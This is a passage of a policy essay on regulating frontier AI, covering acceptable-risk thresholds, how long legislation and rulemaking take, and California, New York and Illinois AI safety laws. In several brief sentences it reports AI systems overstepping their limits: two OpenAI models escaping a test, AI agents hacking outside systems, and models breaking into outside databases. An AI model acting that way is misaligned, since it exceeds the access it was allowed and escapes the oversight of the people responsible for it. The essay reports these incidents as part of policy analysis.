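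Evaluators can already test a model against a capability threshold, though they need a good deal of judgment when the result is close, as in the biology test of Fable 5. Estimates for a risk threshold are much rougher, and there are hardly any past cases of loss of control on which to base estimates of that risk.

### One system and two verdicts

Even if experts could measure an AI system's risks perfectly, people could still disagree about whether those risks were acceptable. Suppose everyone agrees that a hypothetical system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and that it saves 20 lives a year, perhaps by helping hospitals diagnose patients.

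One rule is to approve whatever saves the most lives on average. The system causes

1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 expected death a year

and saves 20 people, so it comes out 19 lives ahead. This rule approves it easily, and would go on approving it until the yearly chance of an accident reached 1 in 50.

Dutch officials use a different rule for chemical plants and similar sites. Their guideline says that the yearly frequency of accidents killing *N* or more people should stay below

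0.001 / *N*²

For 1,000 deaths, the limit is 0.001 divided by a million, or 1 in a billion. The imaginary system's risk is a million times that limit, so the system does not meet the guideline.

The squared *N* means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, attributes this to the public's aversion to large disasters, since people may mind one explosion that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 separate fatal accidents. Without this aversion, the limit would be 0.001/*N*, or 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths, and the system would still be 1,000 times over it. Aversion to disasters therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The guideline also starts from a strict limit and does not count the 20 lives saved.

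A guideline for chemical plants may not suit AI. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues report in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that officials first developed it for filling stations that sold liquefied gas and later extended it to all major industrial hazards. It applies to each site separately, and TU Delft shows how to derive it by dividing a national limit among 1,000 sites. For a single nationwide system, the same formula would allow a 1 in a million chance of 1,000 deaths. The imaginary system would exceed that limit too.

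That formula includes a "policy factor", which is larger for risks that people choose and benefit from. Its proposed values range from 100 for mountain climbing to 0.01 for living near a factory. The Dutch advisers who devised the factor based it on accident statistics, much as Starr had done. It would be hard to choose a value for a frontier model, because its risks fall on bystanders as well as on customers who chose to use it.

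Dutch authorities can approve a site that exceeds the guideline if they explain why, and they must also justify approving one that meets it. An official could cite the 20 lives saved as a reason for an exception. The Netherlands also has not applied the same aversion to disasters everywhere. *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch safety policy, found that cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences gave each death the same weight, however many people died at once.

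Regulators in different fields and countries disagree even more. The British and Swiss figures below come from a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite.

| Rule | Yearly chance of 1,000 deaths it accepts | Yearly chance it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives, with 20 saved each year | Below 1 in 50 | Above 1 in 50 |
| British rule for transporting dangerous substances | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
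| Dutch guideline for industrial sites | Below 1 in a billion | Above 1 in a billion, unless officials justify it |
| Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a billion |

The British and Swiss regulators accept levels of risk that differ by a factor of 100,000. Part of the difference is probably due to what the rules cover, since a national transport network carries more total risk than one tunnel. But that is unlikely to explain all of it.

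A supporter of the imaginary system can point out that refusing it would mean 19 more deaths a year on average. The supporter can add that the system has about a 95% chance of running for 50 years without an accident, by which time it would have saved 1,000 people. An opponent can reply that the people it kills may not be the people it helps, and that 1,000 deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals or destroy a town. Neither is wrong about the facts, so more testing wouldn't settle their disagreement.

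Counting expected deaths can also make a risk look worse. Around 2000, physicists tried to calculate the chance that a new particle collider on Long Island would destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent considered an upper bound of 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, he argued, such a risk would be at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. The true risk was probably far lower than the bound, but physicists who found 1 in 50 million reassuring had made a value judgment, perhaps without noticing.

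### Who chose the level in other fields

Congress set the acceptable level for some cancer risks. The Delaney clause of 1958 bars regulators from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Scientists determine whether an additive causes cancer, but Congress decided that any such risk is unacceptable.

The clause was clear and democratic, but it worked less well over time. Chemists became able to detect far smaller traces than they could in 1958, and animal tests revealed more substances that caused cancer at high doses. The FDA tried to exempt a dye whose lifetime cancer risk it put at no more than 1 in 19 billion, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that a matching clause for colourings allowed no exceptions. Congress itself didn't always want the rule applied. In 1977 it stopped the FDA from banning saccharin, a sweetener popular with dieters and diabetics,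 and in 1996 it adopted a more flexible standard for pesticide residues. The clause is still in force. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food, while saying that the available evidence did not show a danger to people.

For nuclear power, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide what that meant. The president appoints its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission spent several years drafting safety goals, taking public comments and running a trial period. Under the final goals, set in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people in the surrounding area. Those limits are about 1 in 2 million a year for accidents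 and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. Engineers could calculate the risks people already faced, but the commissioners had to choose the 0.1% limit.

In the benzene case of 1980, the US Supreme Court helped decide how much risk is acceptable. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one because it considered no exposure to a carcinogen safe. The court struck down the new limit. Writing for four of the nine justices, John Paul Stevens said that a safe workplace did not have to be free of all risk, and that the agency first had to show a "significant" risk. If a drink of chlorinated water had a 1 in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk clearly wouldn't be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the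 risk significant.

Stevens left the agency to judge risks between those two figures. It has since generally treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working lifetime as significant, adopting as a working standard a figure he had offered as an illustration. Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought Congress should have made the choice itself.

Scientists were essential in all three fields, but officials with public authority set the acceptable level of risk. The Delaney clause shows the danger of writing an absolute rule into a statute when measurement is improving quickly, as it is in AI. The benzene case shows the opposite danger, that a vague word in a statute leaves judges to decide what Congress meant. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have only partly avoided this problem, because it quantified the harm but not its probability.

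### The argument for expert rule

Some scholars accept that these are value judgments but still want experts to have most of the say, because they think the public is bad at judging risk. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, made this argument in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). As an appeals judge, he had heard a case about spending $9.3 million on the last stage of cleaning up a waste dump in New Hampshire. The dump was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised this to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer blamed such spending on public alarm, the reactions of Congress and agencies' pursuit of the last bit of safety. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across the whole government.

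Psychological evidence supports part of Breyer's case. In *Risk Within Reason* (1990), the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi wrote that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times larger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that when cancer was described vividly enough, people paid little attention to how likely it was. Such mistakes can be deadly, as when many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Sunstein concluded that government should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors, and he favoured cost-benefit analysis as a way to tell the two apart.

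That is a sensible principle, but it is often hard to tell which is which. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet the same two lay groups gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They knew that it killed few people, but they were worried about a disaster, which an average leaves out.

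A guide from the National Academies describes laypeople and experts as solving different problems. Experts often use "risk" to mean expected deaths, while other people may also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it and whether the people in danger get any of the benefits. *Science, Values, & Risk* goes further and argues that risk is inherently subjective. That seems too strong, since a bad estimate of how often a reactor fails is wrong whatever anyone's values are. But fairness and control are legitimate concerns, and Fischhoff wanted regulators to consider them openly alongside the numbers in *Acceptable Risk*, a later proposal with the same title as the 1981 book.

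The case for letting experts decide is weaker for frontier AI than for waste dumps. Zeckhauser and Viscusi noted that even scientists may misjudge very small probabilities, and AI experts have less data than toxicologists do to check their estimates against. In a large survey of AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, but more than a third of respondents put it at 10% or higher. A government that wanted to follow the experts would have to choose which ones. Many of them also work for companies whose income depends on how much risk is judged acceptable.

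Public opinion is still not a good way to estimate risk. If voters believed that a harmless model could launch nuclear missiles, officials would be right to tell them that it couldn't. But voters who understood the evidence and still refused to accept a small chance of disaster would not be making an error that experts could correct.

### What experts can and cannot decide

Legislators have long asked how to divide this work. In July 1979 the US Congress held a two-day hearing on how to balance the risks and benefits of technology. In *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (May 2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the risks of frontier models as speculative and remote but possibly catastrophic, and asked, "How should the Legislature weigh these risks?"

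Experts can tell legislators how a model might cause harm, how well its safeguards resist attack, and what range of probabilities the evidence supports. They can judge whether a model meets a limit once someone has set one. They can also point out inconsistencies, such as a government spending 100 times as much to prevent a death from one technology as from another. But they have no special authority to decide how much worse one large disaster is than many small accidents, or whether benefits to a company's customers justify a danger to everyone else.

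It is harder to say which group should decide how to handle uncertainty. Suppose Congress sets a limit of 1 in a million, and two equally qualified teams estimate a model's risk at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the limit. The geometric mean, which analysts often prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is the square root of their product. Here it is 1 in a million, exactly at the limit. The choice between the two averages looks technical, but it could determine whether the company may release the model.

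The Dutch government had a similar problem with its industrial sites, because the results of risk analyses varied by orders of magnitude depending on the engineer's judgment and the model used. Jonkman and colleagues explain that the government then required everyone to use the same risk model, which made permits more consistent but left less room for information about a particular site. An AI regulator could also publish its method in advance, including how it would combine conflicting estimates and how large a safety margin it would add. Developers then couldn't simply look for the expert with the lowest risk estimate, and legislators could object to the method before the regulator applied it to any case. But the regulator would have to revise the method often, because a risk model designed for this year's systems could easily miss what next year's can do.

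## Can legislatures act in time?

A regulator can revise its methods every few months, but a legislature first has to create the regulator and tell it how much risk to allow. Writers on the pacing problem tend to assert that this takes too long. Past disasters give a rough measure of the delay.

### From disaster to statute

The first six events below led to well-known federal laws. The last two also alarmed the public, but no comparable law followed. Each delay runs from the event to the president's signature.

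| Event | Law | Delay | What Congress already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 25, 1938 | 8 months | A drug bill first introduced in 1933 |
| Thalidomide withdrawn in West Germany, November 1961 | Drug amendments, October 10, 1962 | 10 months | A drug bill introduced in April 1961 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 24, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 18, 1990 | 17 months | Bills on oil spills since the 1970s |
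| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2, 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, July 30, 2002 | 8 months | Older proposals for reforming audits |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act, July 21, 2010 | 22 months | No comprehensive bill |
| First Boeing 737 MAX crash, October 29, 2018 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, December 27, 2020 | 26 months | No comprehensive bill |
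| Equifax data breach, disclosed September 7, 2017 | No general data-security law | – | Several bills on data breaches |
| East Palestine train derailment, February 3, 2023 | None before the bill lapsed in January 2025 | – | A bipartisan bill within four weeks |

The median delay for the six laws is just under 14 months, but this figure makes Congress seem faster than it is because it leaves out disasters that produced no law. If Equifax and East Palestine count as delays that never ended, the median for all eight disasters rises to more than 19 months. If most disasters lead to no law, which is quite possible, the median delay across all disasters is infinite.

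The starting dates are also debatable. Few Americans had heard of the thalidomide disaster until the *Washington Post* reported it on July 15, 1962, and President Kennedy signed the amendments 87 days later. Counting from that story would lower the median for the six laws by about a month, but counting from the second 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, wouldn't change it.

Congress can pass a major law within weeks. President Bush signed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed, while new rules for the same banks took 22 months. The rescue gave the Treasury money and wide discretion over how to spend it, whereas the later law had to settle who would regulate what. Most of the delay seems to be the time it takes enough members to agree. A very fast AI law would probably look more like the rescue, with Congress giving the executive broad powers and leaving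 the hard choices for later.

The 737 MAX also shows that slow legislation matters less when an agency already has the power it needs. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, 21 months before Congress changed the law.

### A bill already drafted

In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical. It had not tested the mixture for safety, and no federal law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an elixir, which implied alcohol, when it contained none. Senator Royal Copeland had been trying to pass a new drug law since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added to his bill a requirement that companies show a drug was safe before selling it, and then passed the bill.

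The 1962 amendments began as an attempt to lower drug prices, on which Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959. Other senators had badly weakened his bill by the time Americans learned how narrowly they had escaped thalidomide. Congress then passed a stronger version unanimously. The disaster got the bill passed, but much of the bill addressed other problems. For example, it required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, although nobody doubted that thalidomide worked as a sedative.

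Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s, partly because the House wanted federal law to replace state law and the Senate did not. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons off Alaska, the two chambers agreed not to override state laws.

Sarbanes–Oxley was largely a response to Enron, but a second scandal got it through Congress. A Senate committee approved a tough accounting bill on June 18, 2002. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted hiding $3.8 billion of expenses, and President Bush signed the final law 35 days after that.

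Congress had nothing comparable ready for the two slowest laws. The Treasury published its plan for financial reform nine months after Lehman failed, and House investigators finished their report on the 737 MAX almost two years after the first crash. It is hard to tell from only six cases how much the lack of a draft mattered, especially since Dodd–Frank dealt with nearly the whole financial system, which may also have slowed it. Even a bill that is ready may not pass. A Senate committee approved the railway safety bill about three months after the East Palestine derailment, but the full Senate never voted on it.

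In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why timing matters so much in lawmaking. He drew on 247 interviews he conducted between 1976 and 1979 with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. Kingdon found that three things develop largely separately: officials notice problems, often because of a crisis; specialists work out proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested; and political conditions change, for example after an election. A law becomes likely when someone connects all three during what Kingdon called a policy window. The window usually closes quickly, so people who already have a finished proposal are best placed to use it.

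By this account, the AI bills of 2026 are valuable even if none passes soon. Legislators can draft a bill quickly, but agreeing on one takes longer. Within days of OpenAI's July disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced a bill to let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Semafor reported in September that a bipartisan Senate bill might be days away, but by the end of the month Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, found it unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the election.

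### Long stability and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showed in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy on many subjects barely changes for years and then shifts abruptly. Congress can pay attention to only a few issues at a time and leaves the rest to small groups of committees, agencies and companies, which mostly agree and keep policy as it is. Once critics change how the public sees an issue, other committees, courts and states get involved, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly.

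Nuclear power is one of their examples. In the 1950s, a single congressional committee and the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted the industry. Critics then drew attention to the dangers of nuclear power, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the committee in 1977. The accident at Three Mile Island came later, in 1979, so a disaster did not break up the arrangement.

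If Baumgartner and Jones are right, asking lawmakers to work a little faster would achieve very little, because the delay depends mostly on when they start paying attention. Their account also implies that a law passed during a burst of attention may have to last a long time. Congress created a drug safety review in 1938 and did not strengthen it until 1962. A developer releasing a model every three months would release 96 in that time.

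It is partly justified to worry that legislatures will wait for a disaster, which is a poor way to regulate a technology whose worst accidents might be irreversible. But it does not take a catastrophe at home to prompt legislation. Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies, most of them in Europe, and the 17 cases the FDA found in the United States were enough to prompt legislation there. Serious incidents that do limited harm, such as the hacking of outside systems by AI agents in 2026, could have a similar effect.

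Without such an event, even a popular bill can take a very long time to pass. In 1995, Representative Louise Slaughter of New York introduced a bill to stop employers and health insurers from discriminating against people because of their genes. Few Americans had yet suffered such discrimination, and there was no scandal to force a vote. President Bush signed a version of the bill 13 years later, in 2008. Only one member of Congress had voted against the final text.

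Laws passed in a hurry also have critics. Roberta Romano of Yale Law School argued in 2005 that much of Sarbanes–Oxley consisted of old proposals that reformers had been waiting to use, and that research available at the time gave little reason to think they would prevent fraud. Kingdon's ready-made bill has this drawback, since a proposal that has been around for years may be convenient without being well tested. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said it was essential that Congress tackle AI safety "swiftly, and that we get it right."

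### From statute to working rule

A law that depends on an agency's rule may have no effect for years after the president signs it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act is a recent example on a subject close to AI safety.

Congress passed the act fairly quickly. President Biden signed it on March 15, 2022, ten months after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a line that carries much of the East Coast's fuel. Lawmakers were also reacting to the earlier SolarWinds hack, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Companies that run critical infrastructure would have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But the agency first had to write a rule defining which companies and incidents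 the law covered.

Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule on reporting cyber incidents and another 18 months to finish it (Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The agency published its proposal roughly on time, in April 2024, but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It moved the date to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025) and then to September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, and officials there were still reviewing it on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

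By then almost 56 months had passed since the signing, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to the cybersecurity agency. The agency was about 13 months late, for ordinary reasons. Many commenters wanted a narrower rule that matched other reporting requirements, and a lapse in the department's funding delayed public meetings. But most of the wait, 43 months, was part of the timetable Congress had set.

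Other laws in the table had similar delays. Regulators took more than three years after Dodd–Frank to adopt the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. The Oil Pollution Act let some single-hulled tankers keep operating until 2015, about 25 years after the spill. Some of this time is useful, because public comment lets the people a rule affects point out mistakes, and shipowners need more than a year to replace a fleet.

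Congress can make the important parts of a law take effect much sooner. Most of the 1938 drug act took effect after a year, but the duty to show that a new drug was safe began on the day President Roosevelt signed it. A manufacturer submitted its evidence and could normally start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The agency could begin without a complete set of testing standards because it could judge each application as it came. Sarbanes–Oxley gave the Securities and Exchange Commission 30 days to require chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and the commission met the deadline.

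The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses a similar method. Developers of advanced systems would have to join a federal testing program and hand over requested materials, including code and model weights. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a company that deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would have 360 days after the law passed to send Congress a plan for a permanent system. They would learn from real models while writing that plan, but from the start they would need people who could test those models.

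### State laws without a disaster

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws since September 2025 without an AI disaster forcing them to. Their legislatures have some advantages over Congress. One party controls the governorship and both chambers in each state, and a minority of state senators cannot stop an ordinary bill simply by prolonging debate.

California still needed two attempts. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for specific dangers and be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense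 of security".

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they published that June, warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would manage their own risks but would have to disclose enough for outsiders to check their claims.

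Wiener turned this into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

Shortly before the final votes, legislators removed the requirement to publish risk assessments of models used only inside a company. Developers would instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the week before. The public therefore had very little chance to object to losing access to information about internal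 deployment.

| Law | Signed | Main duties begin | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027, for disclosures to the state and whistleblower protection; January 1, 2028, for safety frameworks | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |

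New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California normally allows.

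Illinois went further, becoming the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's House passed the bill unanimously (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The largest developers could easily pay these fines. The audits begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, a delay about as long as the one in the SAFE AI Act.

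Levi and colleagues describe these laws as part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by contrast, argues that the three are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers will release the same models everywhere. The second description seems more accurate for safety frameworks and incident reports, where the laws overlap heavily. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Few companies would give that up to avoid publishing a document. So a few states can set a minimum standard for the whole country well before Congress acts, though Congress could later override it.

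California's governor signed SB 53 a year after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, and the second bill succeeded that quickly partly because it required less. SB 53 does not let the state block a model, and it sets no level of acceptable risk. It could take effect three months after the signing because developers write their own safety frameworks, so no agency had to write standards first.

### California's law in practice

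In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The study describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. The study argues that an early law should mainly produce information for better laws later.

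More than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, several basic choices still needed attention, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. If frameworks can be vague, a company can comply with the law while telling the public almost nothing. The state may also receive a warning and not act on it if officials can't pick out the urgent reports.

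Singer and colleagues also say California still needs to improve how it evaluates models and assesses companies' claims, ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say it should not be the last law on the subject. The group includes people who helped develop the "trust but verify" approach, and some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services. These connections would tend to make them generous towards the law, which makes their list of its gaps more convincing.

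The study also shows how quickly the evidence changed. In May 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee could reasonably call the risks of frontier models speculative and remote "for the moment". Eighteen months later, Singer and colleagues wrote that previously hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns", with models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases. A legislature that had settled every detail in May 2025 would have relied on evidence that was soon out of date.

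California now seems to be moving towards stronger rules. On November 18, Newsom's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If those standards become law, SB 53 will have been a weak law that led to a stronger one, roughly as its supporters hoped. SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, although the legislature would still have to vote on them.

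### How many releases pass before the rules apply

These delays make it possible to estimate how many models a developer would release between an alarming event and the first binding standards. If Congress takes *D* months to pass a law, most of the law takes another *R* months to apply, and the developer releases a model every *T* months, the number is

(*D* + *R*) / *T*

The six federal laws have a median *D* of about 14 months, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after another 18. With a release every three months (*T*), a developer would make (14 + 18) / 3, or a little over ten, releases in that time. Five frontier developers would together make more than 50.

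| Assumption | Event to law | Law to standards | Releases by one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as Sarbanes–Oxley | 8 months | 18 months | 8 |
| Median delay | 14 months | 18 months | 10 |
| As slow as the 737 MAX law | 26 months | 18 months | 14 |
| Median delay, with a rule as slow as the cyber reporting rule | 14 months | At least 56 months | At least 23 |
| Median delay, with duties that start at signing | 14 months | None | 4 |

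If OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure prompts a law and the delays match the median, the law would be signed in about September 2027 and working standards would be in place in about March 2029.

This estimate is rough, because many releases are minor and Anthropic has released models both faster and slower than once a quarter. Congress has several bills ready, which could shorten the first delay, but it might also pass nothing. Counting releases may understate the problem, because if AI keeps speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes it does, the next ten releases will bring more change than the last ten.

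Six of the ten releases in the median case would come after the president had signed the law. Congress has much more control over the delay between signing and taking effect than over the time it takes to pass a law. A bill's sponsors can change its effective dates with a few words, but nobody can make 60 senators agree by a certain date. If the law's duties began at signing, the number of releases before they applied would fall from ten to four, even if Congress took just as long to pass it.

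### Decisions that would still matter

A decision about whether the public should accept a particular model would mostly be useless if it came after 32 months. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, and no law could recall any weights it had published. Detailed tests would also be out of date, and a threshold based on computing power used in training might miss the most capable models once developers had learned to train them with less. If legislators write such details into a statute, the rules are likely to fit the previous generation of models.

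Decisions about who has authority, and how much risk they may accept, last much longer. The basic 1938 rule that a manufacturer must show a drug is safe before selling it still applies to medicines invented decades later. Congress could similarly decide how likely a catastrophe must be before a regulator has to block a model, whether the developer or the government has to prove its case, and who pays for any harm. Those decisions would not depend on which model is newest. Liability could also apply from the first day, because a court can judge what happened in a particular case without finished technical standards.

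Laws about how people use AI would also usually still matter if they were passed late. A legislature could decide in 2029 that police may not use AI to track people without a warrant, or that a doctor must approve certain treatments, and the law would apply to both old and new models. The change would cost more than in 2027, because hospitals and police forces would have built their work around the systems.

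Automated AI research is the hardest case. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities would probably start only after the 18 months. If AI systems are by then doing most of the work of building their successors, a limit could arrive after the growth it was meant to slow. The commerce secretary's emergency power would be available sooner, but it covers immediate dangers, and a steady acceleration may never look like an immediate danger on any particular day. Congress could put a temporary limit in the statute itself, effective at signing, and require the regulator to replace it once better standards were ready. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research would be simple enough to serve as the temporary limit, provided the law clearly said which models it covered.

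## Can a fast regulator stay answerable to voters?

A waiting period written into a statute would suit some future models badly, and Congress could not vote on every adjustment. The usual compromise is for the legislature to set a goal and some limits, and to delegate the details to an agency that keeps them current. The Clean Air Act, for example, tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. Congress has not substantially rewritten the act since 1990, but the EPA introduced an annual limit on fine particles of 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 and lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

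Unelected officials chose those numbers. Voters can influence those officials only through Congress, the president, the courts and the agency's own procedures, and a regulator that had to wait for all four would not be fast.

### One threshold, from statute to court

Suppose Congress passes a law telling a regulator to block any model that exceeds the imaginary limit used earlier, a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Members have to vote on that limit in public, so voters have the most control over it at this stage.

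The regulator then turns the limit into a test. It proposes that no more than 5% of novices using the model with its safeguards on may produce a workable plan for making a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. This is a rule, so the regulator has to publish a draft and take comments. Suppose officials need three months to write the draft and three more to revise it. White House review can take up to 90 days before each publication, the comment period for an important rule is often 60 days, and a major rule normally can't take effect until 60 days after publication. That adds up to about 16 months, which would be quick. A 2009 Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of 16 federal rules found that they had taken about four years on average. The 18 months in the SAFE AI Act would leave little slack, and the 180 days in the FRONTIER Act would be very tight.

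Anyone can comment until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The guide covers how to measure "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives someone attempting a task. It is voluntary, but a binding test would raise many of the same questions. Comments are a good way to bring evidence to officials, but they are a poor measure of how many people hold a view. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked about internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

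Now a developer submits a model, and 8 of 100 novices succeed. Within days, the regulator can order the company not to release it, because an order about one company does not need public comment. The company sues, pointing out that with only 100 novices, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%, so the test has not clearly shown that the rate exceeds 5%. A good rule would have specified in advance how to treat that uncertainty.

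| Step | Likely time | What people outside government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Congress sets the limit | Months or years | Vote, lobby and testify |
| Regulator turns it into a test | 16 months or more | Comment, then sue over the rule |
| Testers examine the model | Weeks | Usually nothing |
| Regulator blocks the model | Days | The developer can respond |
| Court decides whether to suspend the order | Days to a few months | The developer can sue; others can file briefs |
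| Court rules on the order itself | About a year, or longer with appeals | The same |

The decision on whether to suspend the order matters most in practice, because a developer releasing a model every three months would have about four newer ones by the time a court gave its full ruling.

The courts are also much more open to a developer that wants to release a model than to people who want to stop it. If the regulator saw the same result and did nothing, the developer would have no reason to sue and hardly anyone else could. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used for lethal injections, but the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress could reduce this imbalance by making blocking mandatory and letting citizens sue to enforce it, as it did for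 some duties in the Clean Air Act. But they would still have to show that the model threatened them in particular, which is difficult when everyone shares the risk.

### What Congress may hand over

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, but the Supreme Court has rarely stopped Congress from delegating it. Since 1928 the Court has asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. It has struck down laws for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935.

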